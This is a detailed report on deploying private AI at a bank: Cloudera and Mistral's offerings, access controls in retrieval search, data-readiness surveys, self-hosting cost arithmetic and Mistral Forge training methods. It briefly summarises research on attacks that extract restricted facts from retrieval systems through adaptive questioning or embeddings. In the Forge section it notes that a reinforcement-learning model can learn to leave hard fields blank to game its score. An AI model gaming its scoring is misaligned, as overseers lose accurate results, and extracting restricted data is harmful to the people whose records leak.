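Document-level security in Semantic Search is also unfinished. Cloudera tells customers not to use the on-premises preview in production. In its August guide to the cloud preview, Cloudera (2026) claims that searching inside its platform keeps the source data's authorisation levels "intact", but lists "Security guarantees are not provided" among the limitations. A bank that wants to use this feature now will need either another index or a firm date from Cloudera.

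### When to check permissions

Arceo and Narsing, who work at the software company Red Hat, put documents from several "tenants", such as departments or customers, into one shared system and asked questions that should have returned only one tenant's data. Without access checks, 98–100% of the attempts returned another tenant's data, while with checks none did, and the added delay was negligible. They tested their own design on an open-source system, so the result with checks applies to a careful installation.

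They recommend filtering inside the database, during the search. The alternative is to fetch the ten best passages and then discard those the user may not see. By their account this still prevents leaks, but it makes the search worse. If nine of the ten are confidential, the user gets one passage, even if the index contains plenty of permitted material ranked lower.

Filtering the model's answers while leaving the search open can still expose confidential facts. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter against word-for-word copying. It eliminated the copying of 20-token passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. A filter like this could keep the memo's exact wording from Paul and still let him learn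 that the firm is in trouble.

Another approach avoids a separate index. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, put 50,000 documents and their vectors in a single PostgreSQL database, so that each record and its search entry changed together. This eliminated leaks between tenants and the delay before a change to a record reached the index. The approach suits one department's loan files, but is much harder for a bank whose records are spread over dozens of systems, which is the kind of customer Cloudera wants.

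### How ready organisations think they are

The most quoted figures on whether companies have their data in order come from Cloudera. Tredger's September report on the partnership cited Cloudera's finding that 89% of IT leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa claimed to know where all their data is, but only 26% said it was fully governed. Governed data, roughly, has an owner and enforced rules on quality and access. Cloudera's *The Data Readiness Index 2026* (2026) doesn't define "fully governed", so each respondent had to decide what it meant.

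Cloudera commissioned the survey, and the research firm Researchscape carried it out between 22 January and 3 March 2026. It covered 1,270 IT leaders worldwide at companies with more than 1,000 employees, with results weighted by the GDP of the countries surveyed. Channel Post MEA's *Cloudera Reveals 62% of Saudi Leaders are Failing to Use their Data* reports that more than 300 of them were in EMEA and that 91% of respondents there were confident in their data.

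The gap between 89% and 26% is probably exaggerated. Cloudera's published charts count people as having complete visibility if they answered "extremely true" or "very true", and the EMEA figure appears to use the same count, while "fully governed" includes only those who chose the top answer. Worldwide figures for financial services allow a fairer comparison. On the looser count, 83% had complete visibility and 61% said all or almost all of their data was governed. On the stricter count, 30% found the visibility statement "extremely true" and at most 20% said their data was fully governed. Both gaps are far smaller than 63 points.

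Cloudera also sells products to fix the problem its survey describes. It was careless with at least one number. Its press release says the new survey found that 96% of organisations have integrated AI into core processes, but the full report attributes that finding to the previous year's survey. That earlier survey covered more than 1,500 IT leaders, of whom only 9% said all of their data was available and usable for AI, and another 38% said most of it was (Cloudera, 2025).

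The closest thing to an independent figure comes from *2026 State of Data Integrity and AI Readiness* (2026), for which Drexel LeBow and Precisely surveyed 505 data and analytics leaders in the US, Britain, France and Germany in the second half of 2025. Drexel LeBow, a business school in Philadelphia, led the analysis, but Precisely sells data software too. Of the leaders surveyed, 88% said they had the data readiness they needed for AI, yet 43% named data readiness as one of their biggest obstacles.

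In Drexel LeBow and Precisely's surveys, the share of respondents who considered their data ready for AI rose from 12% to 87% in a year. They think the likely reason is that they asked different people. Over half of the earlier respondents were not managers, and 53% worked at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. The change in company size may explain part of the increase. But Cloudera surveyed only IT leaders, and a bank that wants to know the state of its loan files should ask the people who work with them every day.

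### Checks before connecting a model

The bank should start by giving every source a named owner who knows who may see it and which version is current. In Cloudera's 2026 survey, 63% of respondents said the chief information or technology officer was ultimately accountable for making data ready for AI. That is reasonable for the budget, but the bank needs the head of the credit team to judge whether a credit memo from 2019 still applies. If nobody will take responsibility for a folder, it should stay out of the index.

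The bank should test permissions with real accounts. Someone should log in as Paul and try to get the memo by searching for it, asking the model for it and fetching it directly, then repeat the test after the bank changes Paul's role. Each passage also needs its document's tag, because the search returns passages rather than whole documents. If the bank later trains a model on restricted documents, *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) argues that only people allowed to see all of those documents should use it.

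Duplicates can expose a document even when the access rule on the original is correct. If a colleague once saved the credit memo in a folder open to the whole branch, the index will hold a restricted copy and an open one, and Paul will get the open one. Software can easily find identical files, but scans and lightly edited versions are harder to find. Copies also crowd out other evidence, because RAG Studio uses ten passages per answer by default and four copies of the same page could take up four of them.

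The safest way to handle personal data is to remove what the task doesn't need before indexing. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, includes this among its measures. A loan officer needs the borrower's name and income, but rarely a guarantor's passport number or a letter about an illness. Removing too much makes the search worse. Liu and colleagues cite a method of replacing names and other identifiers that reduced recall, the share of relevant passages that the search finds, by up to 35%. Banks in Germany can consult DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), legal and technical guidance from the country's data-protection authorities.

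Text stored as vectors isn't anonymous, because attackers can recover its approximate content from the numbers. The index therefore needs its own access rules, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The bank should also record which embedding model produced each vector. If it changes the model without re-indexing everything, old and new vectors are no longer comparable, and the search gets worse without any error message.

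The last check is for stale records, and the bank has to repeat it for as long as the system runs. When the bank amends a loan contract, it has to remove the old version from the index or date it clearly. Otherwise, the model may apply a limit that no longer exists. Liu and colleagues describe research in which vectors marked as deleted stayed in a common type of index, where an attacker could still partly reconstruct the text until the operator rebuilt the index. A bank that must erase a borrower's data therefore needs to rebuild the index on a schedule as well as delete the documents.

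## Running a Mistral model on one's own hardware, and what it costs

Once a bank has its loan files in order, it has to choose a model and find machines that can run it. Mistral's current models range from one with 3 billion weights, which fits on a laptop, to one with about a trillion, which needs a very expensive server. Mistral also sells access to its models through a public API at published prices, which a bank can compare with the cost of running the same model itself.

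### The models on offer

Mistral Large 4 is the newest and by far the biggest. Mistral opened it to the public as a preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October, after about three more weeks of training. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its weights are divided into groups called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. Large 4 sends each token through 4 of its 128 experts, plus one that every token uses (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*), so only 49 billion of its 1.05 trillion weights are active for any one token.

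| Model | Weights | Active for each token | Longest input | Likely uses at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 1 million tokens | Writing software, finding security flaws, reviewing a whole credit file in many steps |
| Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | 128 billion | 256,000 tokens | The same kinds of work on a smaller server, with weaker results |
| Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 256,000 tokens | Answering questions from a few documents, general chat |
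| Ministral 3 | 3, 8 or 14 billion | All of them | Up to 256,000 tokens | Sorting letters, extracting simple details, running on small devices |

Mistral aims Large 4 at coding, cybersecurity, finance and manufacturing, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'*. It accepts text and images but produces only text. Users can set its reasoning to low, medium or high, which changes how much text it produces while working towards an answer.

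Medium 3.5 is a dense model, so it uses all of its weights for every token. The Decoder called this a conservative choice, easier to ship as a single model but more expensive to run. The higher cost shows up in *Mistral*, a page where the independent testing company Artificial Analysis compares Mistral's models. Medium 3.5 scores 5 points on the company's overall index and Small 4 scores 4 points, but a task costs $1.04 on Medium 3.5 and only $0.04 on Small 4. Few buyers should pay 26 times as much for one more point unless their own tests show a much bigger difference.

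Small 4 may still be useful to a loan officer who wants to know what a contract says, despite its low score, because the index consists mostly of long, difficult jobs. When Mistral (2026) launched the model in March, it reported a score of 0.72 on a test of reasoning over long documents, which is closer to the loan officer's problem. A bank should try the small model first and switch to a larger one only if the small one makes too many mistakes.

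### How good is Large 4?

Large 4 is far behind the best closed models on hard programming tasks. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, measures whether the person in charge of a software project would accept an AI's changes. Mistral reported a score of 19.7% for Large 4 in October, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

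Among open-weight models, Large 4 is at or near the top for coding. In Mistral's chart, it is just ahead of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 19.3% and GLM-5.3 at 17.8%. It scores 48% on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which Mistral calls effectively tied with GLM-5.3, while using 47% fewer tokens per task. This saving probably matters more to a buyer than a half-point lead, since it nearly halves the text a server has to produce or process for each task.

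Mistral sometimes claims more than its own charts support. It says Large 4 leads open-weight models in defensive security, but the model scores 51% on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. Large 4 does beat leading closed models on one of the index's tests, which requires reproducing and then repairing a real flaw. Mistral explains that several of those models score near zero because they refuse the task. A model that does the work is more useful to a bank's security team than one that refuses, but the result shows little about which model is more skilled.

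Large 4 does less well in overall comparisons. It scores 26 at its high setting and 23 at medium on version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Maier found that it ranked tenth of 23 models in one Artificial Analysis comparison, and notes that Mistral's own model card places it behind the leading Chinese open-weight models. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the preview was also behind models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek on the older index.

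Anyone who looks up these scores will also find a 38 for Large 4, which dates from before Artificial Analysis replaced its index on 27 October. The new index gave the preview 25, though the model had not changed. According to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article, 60% of the new tests are private or have secret answers. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The gap between the best closed model and the best model with published weights grew from 12 points to 26.

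Keeping a test's answers secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Public tests may have inflated the open-weight models' scores more than the closed models' scores, or the new index may contain more of the tasks that open-weight models do badly. Either way, a bank that chose an open-weight model in early October because it seemed only slightly weaker should reconsider.

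Chinese models also compete on the size of the server they need. According to the software developer Simon Willison in *Simon Willison's Weblog*, the weights file for an earlier DeepSeek model, V4 Flash 0731, is 167 gigabytes. That is less than a third the size of the compressed Large 4. A bank that runs a Chinese model on its own servers sends no data to China, but its security team may still distrust a model whose training it can't inspect. Mistral also sells access to Chinese models. According to its *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026), the company hosts Z.ai's models unmodified and directs new customers to GLM-5.3.

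### How much memory the models need

GPUs, the processors that run large AI models, have their own fast memory, and the whole model should fit in it. This includes mixture-of-experts models, because the next token may need any of Large 4's 128 experts, and fetching one from a disk would be far too slow. Large 4 therefore needs enough memory for a trillion weights, even though it does only as much calculation as a 49-billion-weight model.

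The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. At 16 bits, the usual format in training, Large 4 needs 1.05 trillion × 16 / 8 = 2.1 trillion bytes, or 2.1 terabytes. Storing each weight less precisely, called quantisation, reduces the memory needed. NVFP4, the 4-bit format that NVIDIA's newest processors support, also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights, so it uses about 4.5 bits per weight.

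| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits, with scaling factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 4 | 2,100 GB | 1,050 GB | About 590 GB |
| Medium 3.5 | 256 GB | 128 GB | About 72 GB |
| Small 4 | 238 GB | 119 GB | About 67 GB |
| Ministral 3, 14B | 28 GB | 14 GB | About 8 GB |

A server with eight 192-gigabyte processors has 1,536 gigabytes of this memory. Large 4 doesn't fit at 16 bits, so the bank would need a second server or a compressed version. Compressed to 8 bits, the model fits with almost 500 gigabytes to spare. At 4 bits, it fits on four of the eight processors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, likewise reports that Mistral's quantised version runs on four of NVIDIA's B200 or B300 processors.

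The server needs the spare memory to store intermediate results for every token in a request while the model works on it. Without them, it would have to read the whole text again before writing each new word. The amount of memory depends on the model's design. At 100 kilobytes per token, for example, the loan officer's question, with its 15,000 tokens of contract and letters, would take 1.5 gigabytes. Four 192-gigabyte processors have about 178 gigabytes left after loading the 4-bit model, enough for a little over a hundred such questions at once. A single request that used the full million tokens would take 100 gigabytes and make most of the loan officers wait.

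Compression can also make the answers worse. *Mistral Large 3*, a guide to running Large 4's predecessor on the open-source program vLLM, reports that the 4-bit version performed about as well as the 8-bit one on most work. It did worse on inputs longer than 64,000 tokens, and slightly worse on images. The loan question is well below that length, but a full credit file with years of scanned letters may not be. Large 4 may behave differently, and the bank can find out by giving both versions of Large 4 the same long files.

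Small 4 needs much less hardware. Mistral's minimum is "4x NVIDIA HGX H100, 2x NVIDIA HGX H200, or 1x NVIDIA DGX B200". These numbers appear to count single processors, although HGX and DGX are names for systems with several processors each, so a buyer could read the first option as four entire servers. Small 4's 8-bit weights take up 119 gigabytes, and two H200 processors have 282 gigabytes of memory. vLLM's *mistralai/Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603* also gives a command that splits the model over two processors.

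A user on NVIDIA's forum got the 4-bit version of Mistral Small 4 working on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, and posted the instructions in *Running Mistral Small 4 119B NVFP4 on NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10)*. That setup is suitable for three analysts trying the model, but not for serving 2,000 loan officers. The Decoder reported Mistral's statement that Medium 3.5 can run on four processors, which is correct for the 16-bit version if each processor has 80 gigabytes of memory.

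### How Cloudera serves a model

Besides enough memory, the bank needs a service that lets its applications use the model. Cloudera AI Inference, part of Cloudera's platform, loads a model, receives requests and returns answers. In February, seven months before the Mistral deal, Cloudera (2026) announced that customers could run it in their own data centres.

It relies heavily on NVIDIA's software. An NVIDIA NIM is a package that contains a model, or instructions for fetching it, and the programs needed to run it efficiently on particular processors. An administrator starts the package, which loads the model's weights into the processors' memory and opens an address on the bank's network. The loan application then sends its question and documents to that address, much as it would to a public API. Mistral offered Small 4 as a NIM from the day of its release, and NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B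 A6B* names vLLM as the main program that produces the answers.

Cloudera's service also includes NVIDIA's Triton, now called Dynamo-Triton, a server program that can run many kinds of models. Cloudera mentions models for fraud detection, computer vision and voice as well as language models. A bank's staff could therefore manage its existing fraud model and its new language model in one place.

Serving software has a large effect on cost because it determines how many requests share the processors. To write one token, a processor reads the active weights from its memory, which often takes longer than the calculation. If 50 loan officers are waiting for answers, the server can process all 50 requests together and reuse much of what it has read. It then produces many more tokens an hour for almost the same electricity, though each person may wait a little longer. With a single user, most of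 the same expensive machine's capacity goes unused.

Batching is more complicated with mixture-of-experts models, since 50 tokens processed together may need many different experts. These models generally benefit most from many simultaneous requests. A public API receives those from thousands of customers, but a single bank may not have enough.

### Does faster storage help?

GPUs can also sit idle because data doesn't reach them fast enough, a problem known as GPU starvation. Cloudera's partnership with the storage company VAST Data is meant to solve this. VAST supplies the storage and Cloudera supplies the software for preparing, governing and using the data, according to NAND Research's *Cloudera and VAST Data Partner to Build an NVIDIA-Powered Enterprise AI Factory*. NVIDIA's software can speed up some of the data preparation and the search through document vectors.

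If processors sit idle on a server that answers questions about loans, the cause is much more likely to be a lack of questions than slow storage. A server that reads 10,000 tokens a second takes in about 40 kilobytes of text a second, and an ordinary solid-state disk delivers thousands of times as much. Scanned pages are larger than plain text, but they take the model longer to process.

Fast storage helps with other jobs. Building the bank's search index requires reading millions of documents, analyses of large payment tables move far more data than a chat does, and training has to save copies of the model regularly. Fast storage also shortens the time needed to load Large 4. The compressed weights take about ten minutes to load at one gigabyte a second and about one minute at ten gigabytes a second, a useful difference when a server fails at a busy time.

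Cloudera and VAST claim that their system "eliminates" GPU starvation, which is when GPUs sit idle waiting for data. NAND Research found no benchmark data to support this, and no named customer or price. It also warned that teams who don't know both products would have a lot to learn. Before buying the storage, a bank should ask its engineers how often its GPUs are waiting for data.

### When does a server pay for itself?

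Cloudera promises that the costs of running AI on-premises will be predictable and, in the long run, lower. Predictability is easy to grant, since a server costs much the same every month. To test the second promise, one can ask how many tokens a server must process before the same tokens would have cost as much through an API:

break-even tokens per hour = server cost per hour / average API price per token

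Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4. With three input tokens for each output token, the average price is (3 × $0.70 + $2.10) / 4 = $1.05 per million tokens. If a suitable server costs $30 an hour, including electricity, cooling, space and its purchase price spread over its life, it is cheaper than Mistral's API only when it processes more than $30 / $1.05 = 28.6 million tokens an hour, or about 7,900 a second.

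The $30 is an assumption, and the number of tokens the bank needs is proportional to it. If $30 is the price of eight processors and the bank needs only four, it needs half as many tokens. A bank that keeps a second server in case the first fails needs twice as many.

Unusually detailed figures that DeepSeek published for its own service in early 2025 suggest that one server could handle 7,900 tokens a second. According to *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*, each DeepSeek server had eight of NVIDIA's older H800 processors and averaged about 73,700 input tokens a second when reading requests, or 14,800 output tokens a second when writing answers. The input figure includes text that the system had already processed and saved. At those speeds, 7,900 tokens a second, with three input tokens for every output token, would keep one server busy for about a fifth of the time.

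A bank is unlikely to match DeepSeek, which spread a somewhat smaller model over hundreds of servers and had the engineers who designed it. One server with a general-purpose setup will do considerably worse, though newer processors make up some of the difference. Still, 7,900 a second looks achievable. Most organisations will find it harder to supply enough work to keep the server running at that rate day and night.

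### The loan officers again

In the example of the bank, 2,000 staff each ask ten questions every working day, and each question includes 15,000 tokens of documents. If each answer takes 500 tokens, the daily total is 300 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. Through Mistral's API, the input costs $210 and the output $21, for a total of $231 a day, or about $58,000 over 250 working days.

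A server at $30 an hour, running all year, costs about $263,000. On these assumptions, self-hosting costs more than four times as much as using the same model through the API. Keeping the loan files inside the bank may well be worth paying the extra $205,000 a year if its records are confidential.

Almost all of the difference in cost comes from paying for the machine on nights, weekends and holidays. If the bank could rent the same machine for only the eight working hours each working day, it would pay $60,000 a year, nearly the same as the API. Some cloud companies rent processors this way. Switching off a machine the bank has bought would save little, because most of the money went on the purchase.

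A model that writes thousands of reasoning tokens before each answer increases both the API bill and the load on the bank's own server. The bank needs to count those tokens in its trials, even if its staff never see them.

### Idle hours, engineers and software

The server is only part of the cost. Mistral's licence makes the weights free for a bank's own use, but suppose the bank needs two more engineers at $150,000 a year each and pays $100,000 a year for software and support. The $100,000 is a guess, since the joint product has no public price. Staff, software and support would then come to $400,000 a year, or about $46 an hour, which is more than the server costs.

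Now assume that the server can process 16,000 tokens a second, about twice the break-even rate, in the same three-to-one mix. The cost per million tokens depends mainly on how much of the week it is busy:

| Server busy | Machine only | With engineers and software |
|---|---|---|
| All the time | $0.52 | $1.31 |
| Half the time | $1.04 | $2.63 |
| 40 hours a week | $2.19 | $5.52 |
| Mistral's API, for comparison | $1.05 | $1.05 |

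With the engineers and software included, a single server costs more than the API even when it is fully busy. Large organisations can spread the expense, because two engineers can look after more than one server. If the same $400,000 covered ten servers, a fully busy one would cost about $0.60 per million tokens, well below the API. But to keep ten servers fully busy, a bank would have to process about 14 billion tokens a day, roughly 45 times as much as the 2,000 loan officers use.

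The best way to use the server's idle hours is to run work that nobody is waiting for, such as extracting the same twelve details from each loan file overnight. At 16,000 tokens a second, it could process about 50,000 files of this size in 14 hours. The same job would cost nearly $600 through the API at its normal price, while the machine costs $420 for those hours whether or not it is used. This is a saving only if the bank wants the details. Rerunning the job every night on unchanged files would improve the figures without giving the bank anything new.

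### Which API is the bank comparing with?

So far the comparison has been with Mistral's own API for the same model. Sellers of private AI usually compare it with a more expensive rival, and the choice of rival can completely change the result. The table uses the same $30 server and three-to-one mix, and excludes staff and software costs. The price of Medium 3.5 comes from heise online's *Mistral AI*.

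| API | Price per million tokens, input / output | Average | Break-even, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.20 | 42,000 |
| Mistral Large 4 | $0.70 / $2.10 | $1.05 | 7,900 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | $1.50 / $7.50 | $3.00 | 2,800 |
| A closed model at $5 / $25 | $5 / $25 | $10.00 | 830 |

The last row uses the price Anthropic set for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, as an example of an expensive closed model. Compared with paying that price, a server running Large 4 breaks even at 830 tokens a second, or about 2,100 when the cost of engineers and software is included. If Large 4 does the job well enough, a moderately busy bank can save money by switching from such an API to its own server.

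The saving shrinks if the cheaper model fails more often. On FrontierCode, Fable 5.2 succeeds about 2.5 times as often as Large 4. If failed attempts are worthless, Fable could cost 2.5 times as much per attempt and still cost the same per usable result. This leaves out the cost of having someone read and reject the failed attempts, which may well exceed the cost of the tokens on difficult programming. The two models may be equally reliable at pulling a date out of a contract, in which case the bank gains nothing by paying more for Fable.

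Closed models aren't always more expensive. Amplifying, which checked prices on 12 October, lists Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. The $30-an-hour server would have to process 42,000 tokens a second to match that price. A bank whose questions are easy enough for Haiku has no financial reason to run Large 4 itself, though it should also compare Haiku with Small 4, which needs a much cheaper machine.

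Through Mistral's API, Small 4 costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, a weighted average of about $0.26. If two processors cost a quarter as much as the eight-processor server, or $7.50 an hour, the break-even rate is again 7,900 tokens a second. That should be easier to reach, because Small 4 has a quarter of the hardware but uses only about an eighth as many weights per token as Large 4. Small 4 is probably the best model in Mistral's range to self-host for answering many simple questions.

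### Tokens are an imperfect measure

Two models with the same price per token can cost very different amounts per finished task. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, argues that the cost per task is what matters. Artificial Analysis found that the preview of Mistral's Large 4 cost $4.21 and took 40 minutes for an average task on its index. LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called the cost of inference the preview's biggest weakness. The released version costs $2.06 per task and takes 20 minutes. Its medium setting costs $1.41 and scores three points lower on the index, a difference the bank may never notice.

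Repeated text makes the API cheaper than the simple average price. An AI agent that works through a credit file in 30 steps sends much of the same text at every step, and Mistral charges $0.07 per million tokens for input it has recently processed and saved. Artificial Analysis assumes a mix of seven saved input tokens to two new ones and one output token, which lowers Large 4's average price to about $0.40 per million. The $30-an-hour server then has to handle about 21,000 tokens a second to break even. The bank's server can also save and reuse text, so it would process such tokens faster too, but the bank would have to test its own agents to learn how much faster.

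API prices also change. During the preview, Mistral listed a standard price of $1.36 and $4.18 for Large 4 and discounted it by half. The current price is close to the discounted one. At the standard price, the server would have needed only 4,000 tokens a second. An organisation that owns its machines is protected if Mistral raises its prices but doesn't benefit if they fall. A server bought in 2026 has to compete with API prices in 2029, which will probably be lower for models of the same quality.

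Cloudera gives no calculation of this kind to support its claim that long-term costs "remain lower". Its February release contrasts a customer's own data centre with the "volatile costs of the cloud", but gives no figures for either. Wim Stoop was right to say, in the interview Stevens reported, that a public provider's bill rises with use. But the bill for the 2,000 loan officers would have to rise more than fourfold to match the cost of a single server, and more than elevenfold to match the combined cost of the server, engineers and software.

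A bank can replace most of these assumptions with its own numbers in about a week by testing the model on a rented server of the kind it plans to buy. It should replay a typical day's questions and record the tokens processed, the longest wait at the busiest time and the hours the server was idle. Cloudera and Mistral could then quote a price for that workload, including software, support and a spare server.

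## Training a model on the organisation's own data with Mistral Forge

A Mistral model running on a bank's own server may still make mistakes, such as misreading the bank's abbreviations or drafting credit memos that a credit committee would reject. With Forge, the bank could change the model itself by training it further on the bank's records.

Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told VentureBeat at the launch that Forge packages the methods Mistral's scientists use to build its main models. In October Mistral added that it had trained Large 4 in the same environment it offers Forge customers. This shows that the software can train a very large model, but not that a bank would get a better model by using Forge.

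### From loan files to a new model

Suppose the bank wants a model that reads a loan file and drafts the credit memo. It first has to choose which records to train on, turn scanned pages into text and remove duplicates. A model tends to memorise passages that appear thousands of times in its training data, so the bank also needs to reduce the number of copies of standard contract clauses. The model can also learn outdated rules from old memos. If the bank lowered its debt limit from four times profit to three in 2022, every earlier memo uses the wrong limit, and the bank has to remove those memos or mark them with their date. It should also set some files aside to test the finished model.

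The next step is to generate synthetic examples, which are training examples written by a model. Mistral's product page, *Forge*, lists examples for a customer's usual work, rare situations and cases where a company policy applies. A bank with only 40 memos on ship mortgages could have a model write 1,000 variations on them. Loan officers would then need to check a good sample, because a mistake in the first few examples could be repeated in hundreds of others.

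Continued pre-training uses raw text. The training program shows the model part of a passage and checks the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. If that probability is 10%, the program adjusts the weights to raise it slightly, and it repeats this for billions of tokens. Nobody has to write questions or answers, so the bank can use its whole archive of memos and contracts. The model learns to continue documents like these, but this does not by itself teach it to follow a loan officer's instructions.

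Fine-tuning uses examples to train the model for the task. Each example pairs a loan file with the memo a good officer wrote about it, and the program adjusts the weights to make that memo more probable. Forge can do this with less computing power by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, with 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% of the original.

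Some qualities are easier to recognise than to write down. An experienced officer may not be able to define a good memo but can quickly pick the better of two. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such choices. For a preferred memo A and a rejected memo B, the program tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model now gives to a memo, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the bracket rises to 1.39 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. A larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. The loss depends only on the gap between A and B, so training can make both less likely as long as B falls further. Engineers therefore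 often include some ordinary good examples in the training data.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and a program or a person scores them. Say the bank has files from which staff have already extracted twelve details correctly. The model tries each file eight times and gets between seven and eleven details right, and training makes the better attempts more probable. The score needs careful design, because if it deducts points for wrong details but not for missing ones, the model may learn to leave difficult fields blank. A memo is harder to score, so the bank would need people to rate the attempts, or a second model trained to imitate their ratings.

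To support releases, Forge records each version of the model with the data and settings that produced it. The bank can then test a new version against the old one and return to the old one if the new one is worse.

Developers outside Mistral use much the same sequence. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes it in two open projects, SmolLM3 and OLMo 3, which start with large-scale training on selected data and move on to training with examples, preferences and reinforcement learning. Few Forge customers will need every stage. Salamanca claims that Forge gives customers settings Mistral has already tested on its own models, while free tools offer generic ones. Tested settings could save a bank months of failed runs.

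### Where Forge runs and what it costs

Customers can train models on Mistral's own clusters, on its cloud service Mistral Compute or entirely in their own data centre, according to VentureBeat. Those who use their own machines pay Mistral a licence fee for Forge but nothing for computing. They can also pay for help preparing data and for "forward-deployed scientists", Mistral researchers who work alongside the customer's team. Mistral does not publish prices for any of these.

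Salamanca said that when customers train on their own clusters, "we don't see anything of it". That is believable for the software, but less so for a visiting Mistral scientist who helps choose loan files and will probably have to read some. A bank should give such scientists the same contracts and restricted accounts as other contractors. If it trains on Mistral's clusters instead, it has to send the files there, which removes the main reason for bringing AI to the data.

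Salamanca also argued that the training tools from Amazon, Microsoft and Google run only in the cloud and give customers too little control. Amazon's Nova Forge competes directly with Mistral's Forge. *Mistral Forge Takes Aim at RAG. But Who Actually Needs Custom Models?* (Patience, 2026) describes Nova Forge as another set of tools for building proprietary models. At launch, Mistral's Forge worked only with Mistral's models, though Salamanca said support for other open models would follow.

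In its post on the Cloudera partnership, Mistral doesn't explain how Forge would take records from a Cloudera table, or whether the row filters and masks that apply to a loan officer would also apply to a training job. Without these details, a bank should assume that its own engineers will have to export the records for training and apply the access rules.

### What to try first

An organisation should start with retrieval, because it doesn't change the model. When a borrower signs a new contract, the bank replaces the old document, and the next answer can use the new one. The answer can cite its source, and the search can return only documents the employee is allowed to see. A model trained on the old contract has none of these advantages, and the bank has to retrain it when the contract changes.

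Before training the model, the bank can retry questions the model got wrong, pasting the correct pages into each request by hand. If the model now answers correctly, the search was at fault and training the model won't help. If it still misreads the pages, training might help.

| Method | What it changes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The text that the model receives with each question | The search finds the wrong passages, the answer depends on thousands of documents at once, or the model doesn't understand what it reads |
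| Fine-tuning on examples or preferences | How the model does a task: its format, style and habits | The examples contradict each other, or the task needs facts that the model has never seen |
| Continued pre-training | The model's familiarity with a field's language and general knowledge | There is too little text, the facts change often, or the new text crowds out older skills |
| Reinforcement learning | How well the model carries out tasks whose results can be scored | No attempt ever succeeds, or the model finds a way to score well without doing the work |

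Fine-tuning comes second because it needs the fewest examples and the least computing. Continued pre-training makes sense when the model can't handle the language of the documents. Reinforcement learning makes sense when the model can handle the language but fails at a long task that a program can check. These two methods address different problems, and an organisation may never need either.

The advice to start with retrieval has experimental support. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral 7B, an early Mistral model, 910 multiple-choice questions about US events that happened after its training. It got 48% right. Continued pre-training on articles about the events raised this only to 50%, and training on several paraphrases of each article raised it to 59%. With no further training, but with relevant passages supplied alongside each question, the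 model got 88% right. Combining training and retrieval did slightly worse than retrieval alone.

The model in that test was small and old, and the researchers trained it on very little text, so the gap could be much narrower for Large 4 after 100 billion tokens. The paraphrase result is probably the most useful for a Forge customer. It suggests that a model must be trained on a fact in several forms before it can use that fact, which is a good argument for synthetic examples.

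*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, a 2025 study by Lampinen and colleagues, points to a reason. The researchers made up facts that no model could have known, then compared a Gemini model that had the facts in its prompt with one fine-tuned on them. The model with the facts in its prompt was generally better at reversing a statement or drawing a simple conclusion from it, though not on every test. In the bank's case, a model trained on the sentence "Firm A guarantees the loan to Firm B" might not be able to answer who guarantees Firm B's loan, while a model with that sentence in its prompt almost certainly could. Fine-tuning improved when the researchers added such conclusions to the training data.

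### Losing older skills

Training changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so a model that gets better at credit memos can get worse at arithmetic or at following instructions. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, although the decline is often slight.

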